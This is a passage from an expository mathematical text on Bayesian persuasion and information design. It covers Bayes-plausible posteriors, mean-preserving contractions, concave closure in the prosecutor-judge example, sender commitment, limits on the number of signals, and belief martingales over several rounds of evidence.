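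Requiring a compact set of states excludes the prior that statisticians use most often, a normal distribution on the real line. Lipnowski and Ravid require the set of signals to be uncountable and *Polish*, meaning that it has a countable dense subset and is complete under some distance. Their main model has a compact set of states, but they note that their proof applies word for word to any Polish set of states, including the real line.

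The signal space must be uncountable in their version because signals have to label every belief in Δ(Ω), and there are uncountably many beliefs once there are at least two states. Any two uncountable Polish spaces can be matched one-to-one in a way that is measurable in both directions. The interval [0,1] is uncountable and Polish, so a single number between 0 and 1 is enough for a signal, however complicated the state. The matching may be extremely irregular, though, with nearby numbers labelling quite different beliefs.

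### Compactness of the set of plausible distributions

A continuous function on a compact set reaches a highest value. So if the set of Bayes plausible distributions is compact, someone whose payoff depends continuously on the distribution τ has a best experiment. Without compactness, there might be no best experiment, because for each one there could be a better one.

The set of all distributions over beliefs is compact if and only if the set of states is compact. For example, if the state can be any positive integer, the sequence of distributions "certain that the state is 1", "certain that the state is 2" and so on has no limit. *Beyond Unbounded Beliefs* (Kartik, Lee and colleagues, 2022) proves that the set of Bayes plausible distributions for a given prior is still compact if the set of states is Polish and is a union of countably many compact sets, as the real line is.

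Kartik and colleagues' proof uses the fact that if a belief starts at p, the probability that it ends at q or more is at most p / q. Suppose the prior gives the integers above some N a total probability of 0.0001. After any experiment, the probability that the posterior gives those integers 0.01 or more is at most 0.0001 / 0.01 = 0.01. The same N works for every Bayes plausible distribution, so none of them can put much probability on posteriors that give much weight to very distant states. They apply the bound to a whole sequence of compact sets at once, then show that a limit of Bayes plausible distributions is itself Bayes plausible.

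They need the result for a model in which people choose one after another, each with a private signal and a view of some earlier choices. A private signal is useless to people whose beliefs are so firm that it would never change their choice. If a distribution of beliefs is at least some fixed distance from every distribution made up only of such firm beliefs, compactness guarantees that the private signal raises the expected payoff by at least a fixed positive amount.

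### When only the posterior mean matters

A buyer who cares only about the average outcome compares a product's expected value with its price, so the rest of the buyer's belief about the value is irrelevant. In such problems we can replace each posterior with its *posterior mean*, the expected value of a numerical state under that posterior. Let the state Y be a number between 0 and 1 with cumulative distribution function G, so that G(x) is the prior probability that Y is at most x. Let X be the posterior mean and F its cumulative distribution function.

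If Y can only be 0 or 1, the posterior mean is the posterior probability that Y = 1, so by the central theorem every distribution on [0,1] with the same mean as the prior is feasible. If Y can take more than two values, matching the prior mean is not enough. Suppose Y is uniform on [0,1], so its mean is 1/2. No experiment can produce posterior means of 0 and 1 with equal probability, because a posterior mean of 0 requires certainty that Y = 0, and Y equals 0 with probability 0.

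The feasible distributions are exactly the *mean-preserving contractions* of the prior, those that result from averaging some of its values together. To test whether F is one, compare the areas under the two cumulative distribution functions:

∫₀ˣ F(t) dt ≤ ∫₀ˣ G(t) dt for every x between 0 and 1, with equality at x = 1.

The area up to x is the average of max(x − X, 0), the amount by which X falls short of x. F meets the condition if its average shortfall is no larger than G's at every x, and equality at x = 1 means the two distributions have the same mean. We already used this comparison to rank tests in the two-state case.

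*A Rothschild-Stiglitz Approach to Bayesian Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) describes the feasible distributions using these areas, which Rothschild and Stiglitz used in 1970 to represent random quantities. The area under a cumulative distribution function up to x is a convex function of x. For a uniform prior, a perfectly informative experiment gives the curve x²/2, and an uninformative one gives max(x − 1/2, 0). Every convex curve between these two corresponds to a feasible distribution of posterior means.

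Suppose we want the means 1/3 and 2/3 with equal probability. Between 1/3 and 2/3, the area under F is (x − 1/3)/2, and the area under G exceeds it by (x² − x + 1/3)/2, which is smallest at x = 1/2, where it equals 1/24. The test also holds at all other values of x, so some experiment produces these means. The coin flip is one, since the densities 2(1 − θ) and 2θ have means 1/3 and 2/3. For the means a and 1 − a, the gap is (x² − x + a)/2, which is never negative only if a is at least 1/4. The most extreme pair is therefore 1/4 and 3/4, which results from reporting whether θ is above or below 1/2. No experiment produces the means 1/5 and 4/5 with equal probability, even though they also average to 1/2.

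One direction of the result follows quickly from Jensen's inequality, which says that a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function. Let φ be convex. After any signal s, the inequality gives

φ(E[Y | s]) ≤ E[φ(Y) | s].

Averaging both sides over the signals gives E[φ(X)] ≤ E[φ(Y)]. The shortfall max(x − X, 0) is a convex function of X, so the area test is a special case of this inequality. Equality at x = 1 holds because posterior means average to the prior mean. Proving the converse, that every contraction is feasible, again requires constructing an experiment.

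Sato and Shirakawa (2024), in *Feasible Search Behavior*, use the result to study a shopper who pays to inspect products one at a time on a platform that controls what each product page reveals. Weitzman had shown that the shopper should inspect products in decreasing order of reservation value. A product's reservation value z solves c = E[max(X − z, 0)], where c is the cost of inspecting it and X is the posterior mean after inspection. Suppose a product is worth 0 or 1 with equal probability and inspection costs 0.1. A page that reveals nothing gives a reservation value of 0.4, a page that reveals everything gives 0.8, and the platform can reach any value in between by revealing part of the information. If the product's value is instead uniform on [0,1], the lowest reservation value is still 0.4 but the highest is only about 0.55, because the distribution of the posterior mean must be a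 mean-preserving contraction of a less spread-out prior. The platform therefore has less power to move the product up or down the shopper's list, even though the product's expected value is the same.

The test also applies when nobody observes the state. In *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026), a public report about a two-valued state depends on the result of an earlier, imperfect experiment. The report can produce only mean-preserving contractions of the earlier experiment's distribution of posterior means, and it can produce any of them by randomising according to the earlier posterior. With two states, this is the garbling described in the previous section, so a report based on the doctor's 75/25 result can match the 80/40 test but not the 100/50 test.

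### Why this is not Strassen's theorem

Economists often attribute the result on posterior means to Strassen (1965), *The Existence of Probability Measures with Given Marginals*. Ludvig Sinander argues in his note *Not Strassen's theorem* (November 2026) that this is a mistake. By Strassen's theorem, a distribution F is a mean-preserving contraction of a distribution G if and only if there are random variables X and Y, on some probability space, such that X has distribution F, Y has distribution G, and the expected value of Y given X is X.

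Strassen's theorem lets us choose both X and Y, but in an economic model the state Y is given and we can choose only the signal. The hospital needs to know whether a test can produce certain beliefs about its own patients. The theorem guarantees only that a test could produce those beliefs for some group of patients with the same proportion of ill people, not necessarily the hospital's own.

The difference matters when the probability space has no randomness beyond the state, because every signal is then a function of the state. If the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, no signal on that space has posterior means of 1/4 and 3/4. But the distribution that puts probability 1/2 on each of these means is a mean-preserving contraction of the prior, so by Strassen's theorem a suitable pair X and Y exists on some other space.

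This is why Sinander needs the space to be rich, meaning that it contains a random number U that is uniform on [0,1] and independent of Y. U has the same role as the number r in the clinic's test. Here, using U to decide which patients get the wrong result of a 75/25 test can produce the means 1/4 and 3/4. The condition is mild because we can always enlarge a space to satisfy it by attaching an independent uniform number to each outcome. Economists usually assume it without saying so, and defining an experiment by its signal probabilities in each state already includes the randomness.

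Sinander proves that, on a rich space, a given state Y has a signal with posterior means distributed as F if and only if F is a mean-preserving contraction of G. One proof uses Strassen's theorem to obtain a pair X′ and Y′ with the right joint distribution, then uses Kallenberg's transfer theorem to show that U can be used to generate an X that stands in the same relation to the true state Y as X′ does to Y′. Terstiege and Wasser's proof builds a joint distribution of beliefs and states, then takes a similar step by conditioning on the state to obtain the experiment.

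Sinander grants that the confusion is harmless in practice, since the answer is the set of mean-preserving contractions either way. The dispute is about which theorem justifies that answer. Sinander is unsure whom to credit for the theorem and finds versions in Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya (1929), Blackwell (1951) and a 2014 working paper by Kolotilin that lacks a complete proof.

### An explicit signal for any feasible means

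*Constructive Blackwell's Theorem*, by Arieli, Babichenko and Sandomirskiy, gives an explicit experiment, which neither the area test nor Strassen's theorem does. The experiment uses a non-decreasing function h and, in state θ, draws the signal s uniformly from the interval [0, h(θ)]. A signal s rules out every state for which h(θ) is below s, so it sets a lower bound on the state, and higher signals lead to higher posterior means. The paper proves that some h produces exactly the desired distribution of means if the prior gives no single state a positive probability and the area test holds strictly at every x inside the state interval.

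For a uniform prior and the means 1/3 and 2/3 with equal probability, the function is h(θ) = 1/4 for θ up to 1/3 and h(θ) = 1 above that. We can check this directly:

- A signal above 1/4 can come only from states above 1/3. It occurs with probability 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2. All the states above 1/3 are equally likely to produce it, so the posterior is uniform from 1/3 to 1 and its mean is 2/3.
- A signal of 1/4 or less comes from all of the states up to 1/3 and from a quarter of the cases above 1/3. Its probability is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2. States up to 1/3, with a mean of 1/6, make up two thirds of this probability, and states above 1/3, with a mean of 2/3, make up the rest. The posterior mean is 2/3 × 1/6 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 1/3.

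The general formula for h uses a quantity α(t), the probability that the state is above t but the signal is below h(t). When the prior has a density g, the definition of the signal gives

α(t) = h(t) ∫ₜ¹ g(θ)/h(θ) dθ,

because a state θ above t produces a signal below h(t) with probability h(t)/h(θ). Taking logarithms and differentiating turns this into (log h)′ = (log α)′ + g/α, and integrating gives

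h(t) = α(t) exp(∫ g(x)/α(x) dx),

where the integral runs from any fixed starting point to t. The starting point only multiplies h by a constant, which rescales the signal without changing what it reveals.

We can find α from F and G without knowing h. Plot the areas under F and G as two curves. The tangent to the G curve at t, extended to the right, first meets the F curve at a point T, and α(t) = F(T) − G(t). In the example, α(t) is 1/2 − t for t below 1/3, where F(T) = 1/2, and 1 − t for t above 1/3, where F(T) = 1. In each range the exponential factor is proportional to 1/α(t), so h is constant. At t = 1/3, α jumps from 1/6 to 2/3, so h becomes four times as large, as it should.

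A smoother example in the paper has the same uniform prior and the target F(x) = 3x² − 2x³. The draft labels this distribution Beta(1,1), which is the uniform distribution, but the formula is for Beta(2,2), whose density 6x(1 − x) is a hump centred on 1/2. The recipe gives h(θ) = θ^(3/2). The posterior mean after a signal s is then the cube root of s, so the mean is at most x when s is at most x³, which has probability 3x² − 2x³, as required. The draft's use of "majorizes" for the less spread-out distribution can also mislead, because for lists of numbers the word usually applies to the more spread-out one.

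If the area test holds with equality at some points inside the interval, those points divide the states into ranges. The experiment then reveals which range contains the state and uses a signal of the same type within that range. For example, with the extreme pair of means 1/4 and 3/4, the two areas are equal at x = 1/2, so the experiment must reveal whether the state is above or below 1/2 and can reveal nothing else.

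### Different experiments with the same means

A distribution of full posteriors determines the experiment, except for the names of the signals and how the experiment splits the same belief among several signals, while a distribution of posterior means determines much less. With a uniform prior, at least three different experiments produce the means 1/3 and 2/3 with equal probability. One is the coin flip, another is the signal on [0, h(θ)], and the third, also from Arieli and colleagues, reports whether θ lies between 1/12 and 7/12.

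| Experiment | Probability, in state θ, of a signal with mean 2/3 | Chance of guessing correctly whether θ is above 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| One flip of the coin | θ | 3/4 |
| Uniform signal on [0, h(θ)] | 0 up to 1/3, then 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Report whether θ is between 1/12 and 7/12 | 0 inside the range, 1 outside | 5/6 |

A buyer who cares only about the expected value of θ would find all three equally useful. Someone who has to guess whether θ is above 1/2 would prefer the third. Its drawback is that it gives states below 1/12 the higher mean. A seller whose product has a value in that range would welcome this, which matters if sellers decide whether to submit their products for testing.

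### Splitting one signal into many

If uniform signals with functions h₁, …, h_k are independent given the state, then seeing all of them is equivalent to seeing a single uniform signal whose function is the product h₁⋯h_k.

To see why, let b be a possible lower bound on the state. When each function h_i is continuous and increasing, signal i sets a bound no higher than b with probability h_i(b)/h_i(θ) in state θ. The signals are independent, so the probability that none of them sets a higher bound is the product of these ratios, h(b)/h(θ), where h is the product of the functions h_i. The highest bound therefore has the same distribution as the bound from a single signal with function h, and it contains everything the separate signals reveal about the state.

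The Allies faced a problem of this kind in the Second World War, when they estimated German tank production from the serial numbers on captured tanks. If θ tanks were produced and each was equally likely to be captured, the serial number on a captured tank is roughly a uniform signal on [0, θ]. The numbers on k captured tanks are equivalent to one signal with h(θ) = θᵏ, and only the highest number matters for estimating θ.

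Conversely, any uniform signal with function h is equivalent to k independent signals, each with function h^(1/k). The experiment with means 1/3 and 2/3 is therefore equivalent to two independent signals with h(θ) = 1/2 for θ up to 1/3 and h(θ) = 1 above it. If either signal exceeds 1/2, the state must be above 1/3, so the posterior mean is 2/3. If neither does, the posterior mean is 1/3. Arieli and colleagues conclude that if the prior has no atoms (no single state has positive probability), any distribution of means that passes the area test strictly can come from k identical independent signals, for any k.

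With two states, a test usually cannot be split into two independent informative tests. The 75/25 test, for example, multiplies the doctor's odds by 3 or by 1/3. If it were equivalent to two independent tests, each of which could multiply the odds by a lower or a higher positive number, the odds would have at least three possible values, one after two low results, one after two high results and at least one in between. The 75/25 test produces only two values, so it cannot be split.

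An exception arises when one result is conclusive, because multiplying the odds by zero gives zero whatever the other test's result. Arieli and colleagues say that in two-state persuasion problems a sender does worse when it must split the evidence into several independent signals. But the exception applies to the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, because the investigation clears only innocent defendants. If two independent investigations each incriminated every guilty defendant and about 65% of innocent ones, three sevenths of innocent defendants would be incriminated by both. If the judge convicts only when both investigations incriminate the defendant, the conviction rate is still 60%.

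## Choosing information by choosing posteriors

The central theorem makes the prosecutor's choice of investigation much easier to analyse. An investigation can have any number of results, with any probabilities in each state, so the prosecutor could never compare all possible investigations. But the judge's verdict depends only on the belief a result leads to, so the prosecutor can first choose a Bayes plausible distribution of beliefs and then use the construction formula to find an investigation that produces it.

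Kamenica and Gentzkow built their model of Bayesian persuasion on this step. A *sender* and a *receiver* start with the same prior μ0, and the sender chooses an experiment. The receiver sees the experiment and the resulting signal, updates by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected payoff. The sender's payoff depends on that action and perhaps on the state. The sender cannot pay the receiver or change the receiver's payoffs, so the sender can influence the receiver only through information. If two actions are equally good for the receiver, the receiver takes the one that the sender prefers.

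Let v(μ) be the sender's expected payoff when the receiver's belief is μ. The sender's problem is then to choose τ to

maximise Σ_μ τ(μ) v(μ) subject to Σ_μ τ(μ) μ = μ0.

The experiment π no longer appears. The sender looks for the best distribution of posteriors, and Bayes plausibility is the only constraint.

### The prosecutor and the judge

The judge earns 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, and so convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor earns 1 for a conviction, whether or not the defendant is guilty. So v(μ) is 0 when μ is below 0.5 and 1 otherwise.

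The prior probability of guilt is 0.3, so without an investigation the judge acquits everyone. An investigation that always reveals the truth leads to convictions in 30% of cases. The best investigation incriminates all of the guilty and 3/7 of the innocent, so the judge's belief in guilt is 0.5 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4.

The conviction rate of 60% is the highest that the bound p / q allows. It would be lower if the judge convicted at a belief of 0.8, because the convicted group would then include a larger share of guilty defendants than the judge requires. It would also be lower if the judge acquitted at a belief of 0.1, because some guilty defendants would then be acquitted.

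The judge knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to produce convictions, and still convicts 60% of defendants while believing that only 30% are guilty. The judge is no worse off than without an investigation. Acquitting everyone would give the right verdict for the 70 innocent defendants in every hundred, and with the investigation the judge also gets 70 verdicts right, by convicting the 30 who are guilty and acquitting 40 who are innocent. All of the benefit from the investigation therefore goes to the prosecutor, whereas full disclosure would make every verdict right.

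### The concave closure

With two states, one can solve the sender's problem by plotting v(μ) against the belief μ. An experiment with two posteriors corresponds to two points on this graph. The weights that average the two beliefs to the prior also average the two payoffs, so the sender's expected payoff is the height of the straight line between the points, measured at the prior. By the central theorem, the sender can use any such line that passes over the prior, and should use the one that is highest there.

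Repeating this for every prior gives a new function, the *concave closure* of v, written cav v. Aumann and Maschler used the same construction for repeated games and called it the concavification. A function is concave if its value at an average of beliefs is at least the average of its values at those beliefs. The concave closure is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below v.

To see why no experiment can do better than cav v(μ0), take any concave function f that is nowhere below v. For every Bayes plausible τ,

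Σ_μ τ(μ) v(μ) ≤ Σ_μ τ(μ) f(μ) ≤ f(μ0).

The first step holds because f is at least as high as v, and the second because f is concave and the posteriors average to μ0. Since cav v is also concave and at least as high as v, cav v(μ0) is an upper bound, and the highest line reaches it. The rule for ties matters because if the judge acquitted at a belief of exactly 0.5, the prosecutor could get as close to 60% as desired but never reach it.

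For the prosecutor, cav v(μ) is 2μ when μ ≤ 0.5 and 1 when μ > 0.5. The table lists conviction rates for several priors.

| Prior probability of guilt | No investigation | Full disclosure | Best investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 30% | 60% |
| 0.45 | 0% | 45% | 90% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 60% | 100% |

The prosecutor gains from an investigation only where cav v is above v, at priors between 0 and 0.5. At a prior of 0.6 the judge already convicts everyone, so evidence could only help the defendants.

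If v is concave, it equals its concave closure, so revealing nothing is optimal for the sender. If v is convex, its concave closure is the line joining the two ends of its graph, so full disclosure is optimal.

### Lobbyists and sellers

With many states, the graph is impossible to draw, but Kamenica and Gentzkow find conditions that do not require it. The sender gains from persuasion if there is some belief that the sender would want to share if they held it, and if the receiver's default action (the one they would take at the prior) is better for the receiver than every other action by a clear margin. The sender can then shift the receiver's belief slightly in the unhelpful direction without changing the receiver's action, and balance this with an occasional large shift in the helpful direction. If the receiver has finitely many actions, the second condition holds for almost every prior.

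Their lobbying example uses the shape of v. A politician chooses a policy between 0 and 1 and wants it to match the socially best policy ω, so the choice equals the posterior mean m. A lobbyist wants the policy αω + (1 − α)ω*, where ω* is a fixed number above 1 and α measures how much the lobbyist cares about the social optimum. Each loses the square of the distance between the chosen policy and the one they want. After expanding the square, the lobbyist's expected payoff is

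v(μ) = (2α − 1) m² + terms that are linear in μ.

Because posteriors average to the prior, the linear terms have the same average under every experiment, and only the first term matters. It is convex if α is above 1/2, so the lobbyist should commission a study that reveals everything. If α is below 1/2, it is concave, and the lobbyist should commission no study. The extreme policy ω* does not affect this choice. Yet studies that an industry pays for often favour it more than independent ones do. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that the audience for such studies may not be fully rational, that lobbyists may be able to distort the results, or that their payoffs may differ from those in the example.

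When v depends only on the posterior mean, the concave closure of v plotted against that mean shows whether the sender gains from persuasion, but it gives only an upper bound on the payoff. Suppose a program's value to a customer is uniform between 0 and 1, and the customer buys if its expected value is at least 2/3. On the graph, the seller's best outcome is a mean of 2/3 with probability 0.75 and a mean of 0 otherwise. No experiment can produce this, because a quarter of customers would have to be certain that the program is worthless to them, and a value of exactly 0 has probability zero. The best the seller can do is offer a trial version that shows only whether the value is above 1/3. Two thirds of customers then have a posterior mean of exactly 2/3 and buy.

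### Why the sender must commit

Suppose the prosecutor investigated in private and could report any result. The prosecutor would report incriminating evidence against every defendant, so the judge would ignore the report, and the conviction rate would fall from 60% to 0. The model rules this out by assuming that the sender chooses the experiment openly and cannot distort or hide the signal.

Kamenica and Gentzkow list settings where this is roughly true. In *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Medical journals require researchers to register a trial before enrolling patients. A soft-drink maker that runs a public taste test lets customers see both the test and its result.

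The commitment assumption can also be relaxed. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the outcomes are the same if the sender can withhold a result but not forge one, the receiver knows which experiment the sender ran, and the receiver has a single best action at every belief. A judge who hears nothing can infer that the result was bad for the prosecutor, who would have shown a good one. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that commitment gives the sender at least as high a payoff as any other form of communication. In any game where the sender passes messages to the receiver, each message can be replaced with a recommendation to take the action it led to. The receiver still wants to follow the recommendation, and a sender who can commit can send it. The value cav v(μ0) is therefore an upper bound on the sender's payoff, even if the sender can lie.

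A sender who commits to one experiment may be able to run others in secret and publish only the helpful results. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) cites drug trials as an example. Of 4,209 trials whose sponsors had to report results to the American regulator in 2018 and 2019, only 40.9% met the one-year deadline. In the paper's model, a receiver takes action 0 if the probability of a good state is below 1/3, action 3 if it is above 2/3, and action 2 in between. The sender's payoff equals the action. From a prior of 1/2, the best experiment produces beliefs of 1/3 and 2/3 with equal probability and gives the sender an average payoff of 2.5.

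At a belief of 1/3, however, the sender would gain from secretly running a perfect test and disclosing the result only if the state is good. A receiver who suspects this will treat silence as bad news, and if the belief falls below 1/3, the action drops from 2 to 0. Dai and colleagues show that the sender cannot get the full 2.5 if the receiver is uncertain enough about how many extra experiments the sender can run. If the receiver knows how many, the sender can run that many useless experiments and disclose them all, which proves that nothing is hidden.

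The prosecutor's investigation does not have this problem. At a belief of 0.5 the judge already convicts, and at 0 no further evidence could change the judge's mind. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) shows that a sender who chooses what to disclose can sometimes get the full payoff even if the sender might have been unable to run an experiment. If the sender cares only about the receiver's action, this requires that silence lead to the worst action that the best experiment would produce.

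### How many signals a sender needs

A sender never needs more signals than the receiver has actions. If two signals lead to the same action, the sender can merge them, because an action that is best at two beliefs is also best at their average. Each remaining signal is in effect a recommendation, such as "convict".

The sender never needs more signals than there are states. Suppose the prosecutor's investigation led to beliefs of 0, 0.2 and 0.5 with probabilities 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, so the conviction rate was 50%. The belief 0.2 is an average of 0 and 0.5, with weights 0.6 and 0.4. Splitting its probability between 0 and 0.5 in those proportions gives 0 with probability 0.4 and 0.5 with probability 0.6, which raises the conviction rate to 60%.

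The same step works for any number of states n. The weights on the posteriors must satisfy n equations: they must add up to one, and the average posterior must match the prior in n − 1 states, which makes it match in the last state too. With more than n posteriors, the sender can shift the weights in some direction, or in the opposite one, and keep all n equations true. The sender's payoff changes in proportion to the shift, so at least one of the two directions does not lower it. The sender can keep going in that direction until one weight reaches zero, then drop that posterior. Repeating this leaves at most n posteriors.

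Each extra requirement on the average adds an equation. Doval and Skreta (2021) prove in *Constrained Information Design* that with K such constraints the sender may need up to n + K posteriors. They consider a judge who has time for either the prosecutor's evidence or another source, and who will choose the prosecutor's only if it is at least as useful. Suppose the other source would make 80% of verdicts right. Out of every 100 defendants, the prosecutor's best investigation then incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 20 who are innocent. The judge convicts these 50, believing each is guilty with probability 0.6. The bound allows three posteriors here, but two are enough.

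### Too few signals

Sometimes the sender has fewer signals than the best experiment needs. Aybas and Turkel (2026), in *Persuasion with Coarse Communication*, give the example of a loan officer who must fit all the information about a borrower into a bank's fixed set of grades. The sender's best payoff with k signals is the highest average of v over at most k posteriors that average to the prior, and this payoff may be below cav v(μ0).

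Suppose a company sells one drug for a cold, one for influenza and one for pneumonia, and earns the same from each. The prior probabilities of the illnesses are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the doctor prescribes a drug only when at least 80% sure the patient has the illness it treats. With three signals, the company can reveal the illness, so the doctor always prescribes. With two signals, at least one must leave the doctor unwilling to prescribe, because the posteriors must average to the prior. Prescribing a different drug after each signal would require two illnesses with a combined prior of at least 0.8, but the highest combined prior is 0.75. Prescribing the same drug after both would require one illness with a prior of at least 0.8, but the highest prior is 0.5.

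One signal must therefore lead to no prescription, and the company should aim the other at the most common illness. The best posteriors for the company are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), with probability 0.625, and (0, 0.5, 0.5), with probability 0.375. If the doctor's threshold were 0.75, the company could get a prescription every time by aiming one signal at colds and the other at influenza, with two-thirds of the pneumonia patients assigned to the cold signal and the rest to the influenza signal.

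With two signals, both posteriors lie on a line through the prior. The sender can pick a line and solve an ordinary two-state problem along it, and the hard part is picking the line. Aybas and Turkel extend this to k signals. They also show that if the sender's lowest possible payoff is 0 and k is at least 2, adding one more signal raises the best payoff by at most 2/(k − 1) times its value with k signals.

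The proof starts with the best experiment with k + 1 signals, whose payoff is a sum of one contribution from each signal. The two smallest contributions make up at most 2/(k + 1) of the total, so merging those two signals loses at most that share. Therefore k signals can achieve at least (k − 1)/(k + 1) of the payoff with k + 1, and rearranging gives the bound. The bound can be exact, as when three illnesses are equally likely and the doctor prescribes only when certain. The doctor then prescribes a third of the time with two signals and every time with three, so the third signal adds twice the original payoff.

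For problems with finitely many states and actions, an earlier version of the paper shows that the sender needs to check only a finite list of candidates, but the list can be far too long to check in practice. *Persuasion with Limited Communication* (2016) proves that, when the number of signals is capped, it is NP-hard to find an experiment that achieves any fixed fraction of the best payoff, so no efficient method can guarantee even 1% of that payoff unless P = NP.

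### Detecting an unknown sender

So far the sender's aims have been known. Mensch (2025), in *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion*, starts from the receiver's choices and asks whether any sender could explain them. An analyst knows the prior, the receiver's payoffs and how often the receiver takes each action in each state, but nothing about the sender's payoffs. Treating each action as a signal, the analyst uses Bayes' rule to calculate its *revealed posterior*, such as the share of convicted defendants who are guilty. Mensch assumes only that a sender who provides information strictly gains from it, since an indifferent sender could explain almost any data.

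The data must meet two conditions. Each action must be the receiver's best choice at its revealed posterior, and it must be impossible to rearrange the posteriors so that the belief sometimes stays at the prior without changing the probability of any action in any state.

To illustrate the second test, suppose a judge with a prior of 0.3 convicts half of the defendants, at a revealed posterior of 0.5, and acquits the other half, at 0.1. The belief 0.1 is an average of 0 and 0.3, with weights 2/3 and 1/3. The judge would acquit at both, so replacing 0.1 with these two beliefs changes neither the verdict probabilities in either state nor any sender's payoff. But in a sixth of all cases the judge would now be at the prior, having learned nothing. A sender who gains from persuasion could do better than under either distribution by running an informative experiment in those cases, so no such sender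 would choose the original distribution, whatever their aims.

Mensch shows that when the receiver always faces the same set of actions, informative data fail the second test if and only if the revealed posterior for the receiver's default action could move further from the prior without changing the receiver's choice. In the judge example, the data therefore pass only if every acquitted defendant is innocent. Posteriors of 0 and 0.6 pass because they fully satisfy a sender who wants only to avoid acquitting the guilty.

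The test is stricter for a sender who cares only about the action, because a rearrangement then has to preserve only the overall probability of each action. Suppose the posteriors are 0 and 0.6, each with probability 0.5. The convictions could instead occur at 0.5, and the acquittals at a mixture of 0 and 0.3 that averages 0.1. Some of the acquittals would then be at the prior, so a prosecutor who wanted only convictions could not have produced the original data. When the receiver chooses from several sets of actions, a rearrangement can also exchange posteriors between the sets, so the data can fail as a whole even if the choices from each set pass separately.

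A person's choices may also vary because they gathered costly information themselves. Mensch gives one example of choice data that this can explain but information from a sender cannot, and another where the reverse is true.

The test is hard to apply outside a laboratory, because the analyst must know the true state in each case and the receivers' priors and payoffs, and must observe many decisions by people with the same preferences. Mensch suggests news websites as a possible source of data, since a company with a political slant chooses which stories to run and how to word the headlines, and the site can record who clicks on what. Even there, the analyst would have to make assumptions about the readers' priors and preferences and allow for error in their choices.

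## Evidence that arrives in several rounds

Suppose the doctor orders the 75/25 test twice, and the two results are independent given the patient's health. Each positive triples the odds of illness and each negative divides them by three, so a belief that starts at 0.25 can follow four paths.

| First result | Second result | Belief over time | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 | 0.1875 |
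| Positive | Negative | 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| Negative | Positive | 0.25, 0.1, 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| Negative | Negative | 0.25, 0.1, 0.036 | 0.4375 |

Each round is an experiment of its own, and its prior is the belief the doctor holds when the round begins. The one-round result therefore applies again each time. After a first positive, the second test moves the belief to 0.75 or 0.25 with equal probability, which averages 0.5. After a first negative, a positive has probability 0.3, and 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.036 is 0.1. If μ_t is the belief after round t, then

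E[μ_{t+1} | everything seen up to round t] = μ_t.

This is the martingale property, and a process that has it is a *martingale*. The condition must hold after every possible history, which is stronger than requiring that changes in belief average to zero overall. A forecaster who overshoots on every piece of news and takes back half of the change the next day violates it, because anyone who knew yesterday's change could predict today's, even if the rises and falls cancel over a year. Applying the equation repeatedly shows that the current belief is also the expected belief after any number of further rounds.

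### Choosing the whole path

The converse also extends to several rounds. In *Suspense and Surprise*, Ely, Frankel and Kamenica (2015) study how a mystery novelist or the designer of a sport might reveal information to an audience over time. An *information policy* specifies which experiment to run in each round, given the audience's current belief. They prove that every *Markov* belief martingale results from some information policy. A belief martingale is Markov if the probabilities for the next belief depend only on the round and the current belief.

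The proof uses the one-round construction over and over. Suppose the process should move from the belief μ to the belief μ′ with probability τ(μ′|μ). Whenever the audience holds μ, run an experiment that sends the signal μ′ in state ω with probability

τ(μ′|μ) μ′(ω) / μ(ω).

This is the earlier formula with the current belief in place of the prior, and it works for the same reason.

For example, a hospital might want the doctor's belief that a patient is ill to move from 0.25 to either 0.4 or 0.1, with equal probability, and then to either 0.5 or 0. For the average belief to stay the same in the second round, a belief of 0.4 must move to 0.5 with probability 0.8, and a belief of 0.1 must do so with probability 0.2. The formula gives a first test that is positive for 80% of ill patients and 40% of healthy ones. The second test should be positive for every ill patient. It should also be positive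 for two thirds of healthy patients if the first result was positive, but only a ninth if it was negative, so the laboratory must know the first result before running the second test.

Sometimes the next step should depend on how the belief reached its current value. A doctor who has seen one positive and one negative result is back at 0.25 in either order, but a hospital might want a third test only when the positive came first. The construction still works if the policy assigns an experiment to each history instead of each belief. *Attention Capture* (2022) describes such plans as distributions over whole paths of beliefs, and attaches a message to each belief to distinguish histories with the same beliefs but different futures. Ely and colleagues can ignore these cases because the audience's enjoyment in their model adds up round by round.

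### Many paths to the same posteriors

The hospital's two rounds end with a belief of 0.5 or 0, each with probability one half. The single test that is positive for all of the ill and a third of the healthy produces the same distribution of beliefs. The hospital's two tests combined also have a positive rate of one third among the healthy, since 0.4 × 2/3 + 0.6 × 1/9 = 1/3.

In general, we can treat a sequence of results as one signal from one large experiment. The final distribution of posteriors is therefore Bayes plausible, and a single experiment can produce it. Most such distributions can also be reached in stages, through any intermediate distributions, as long as each stage's distribution is a mean-preserving spread of the one before. Someone who acts only at the end and does not mind waiting has no reason to prefer one sequence of stages to another.

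This freedom disappears if every round has to repeat the same experiment. However many independent 75/25 tests the doctor orders, the odds of illness are 1 to 3 multiplied by a power of three, so the belief can be 0.1, 0.5 or 0.75 but never 0.4. Fixing the number of tests in advance leaves only one possible distribution. Deciding after each result whether to continue allows many more, but they all use beliefs from the same list. (With a continuous state and a posterior mean as the target, identical independent signals can do much more, as the uniform signals of Arieli and colleagues showed.)

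When evidence arrives continuously and there are two states, each Bayes plausible distribution can be produced by some rule for when to stop. Morris and Strack (2019) prove this in *The Wald Problem and the Relation of Sequential Sampling and Ex-Ante Information*, using a model that goes back to Abraham Wald in 1945. A person watches a noisy signal that drifts upwards in one state and downwards in the other, and may stop at any time. The belief moves without jumps, so it passes through every value on its way.

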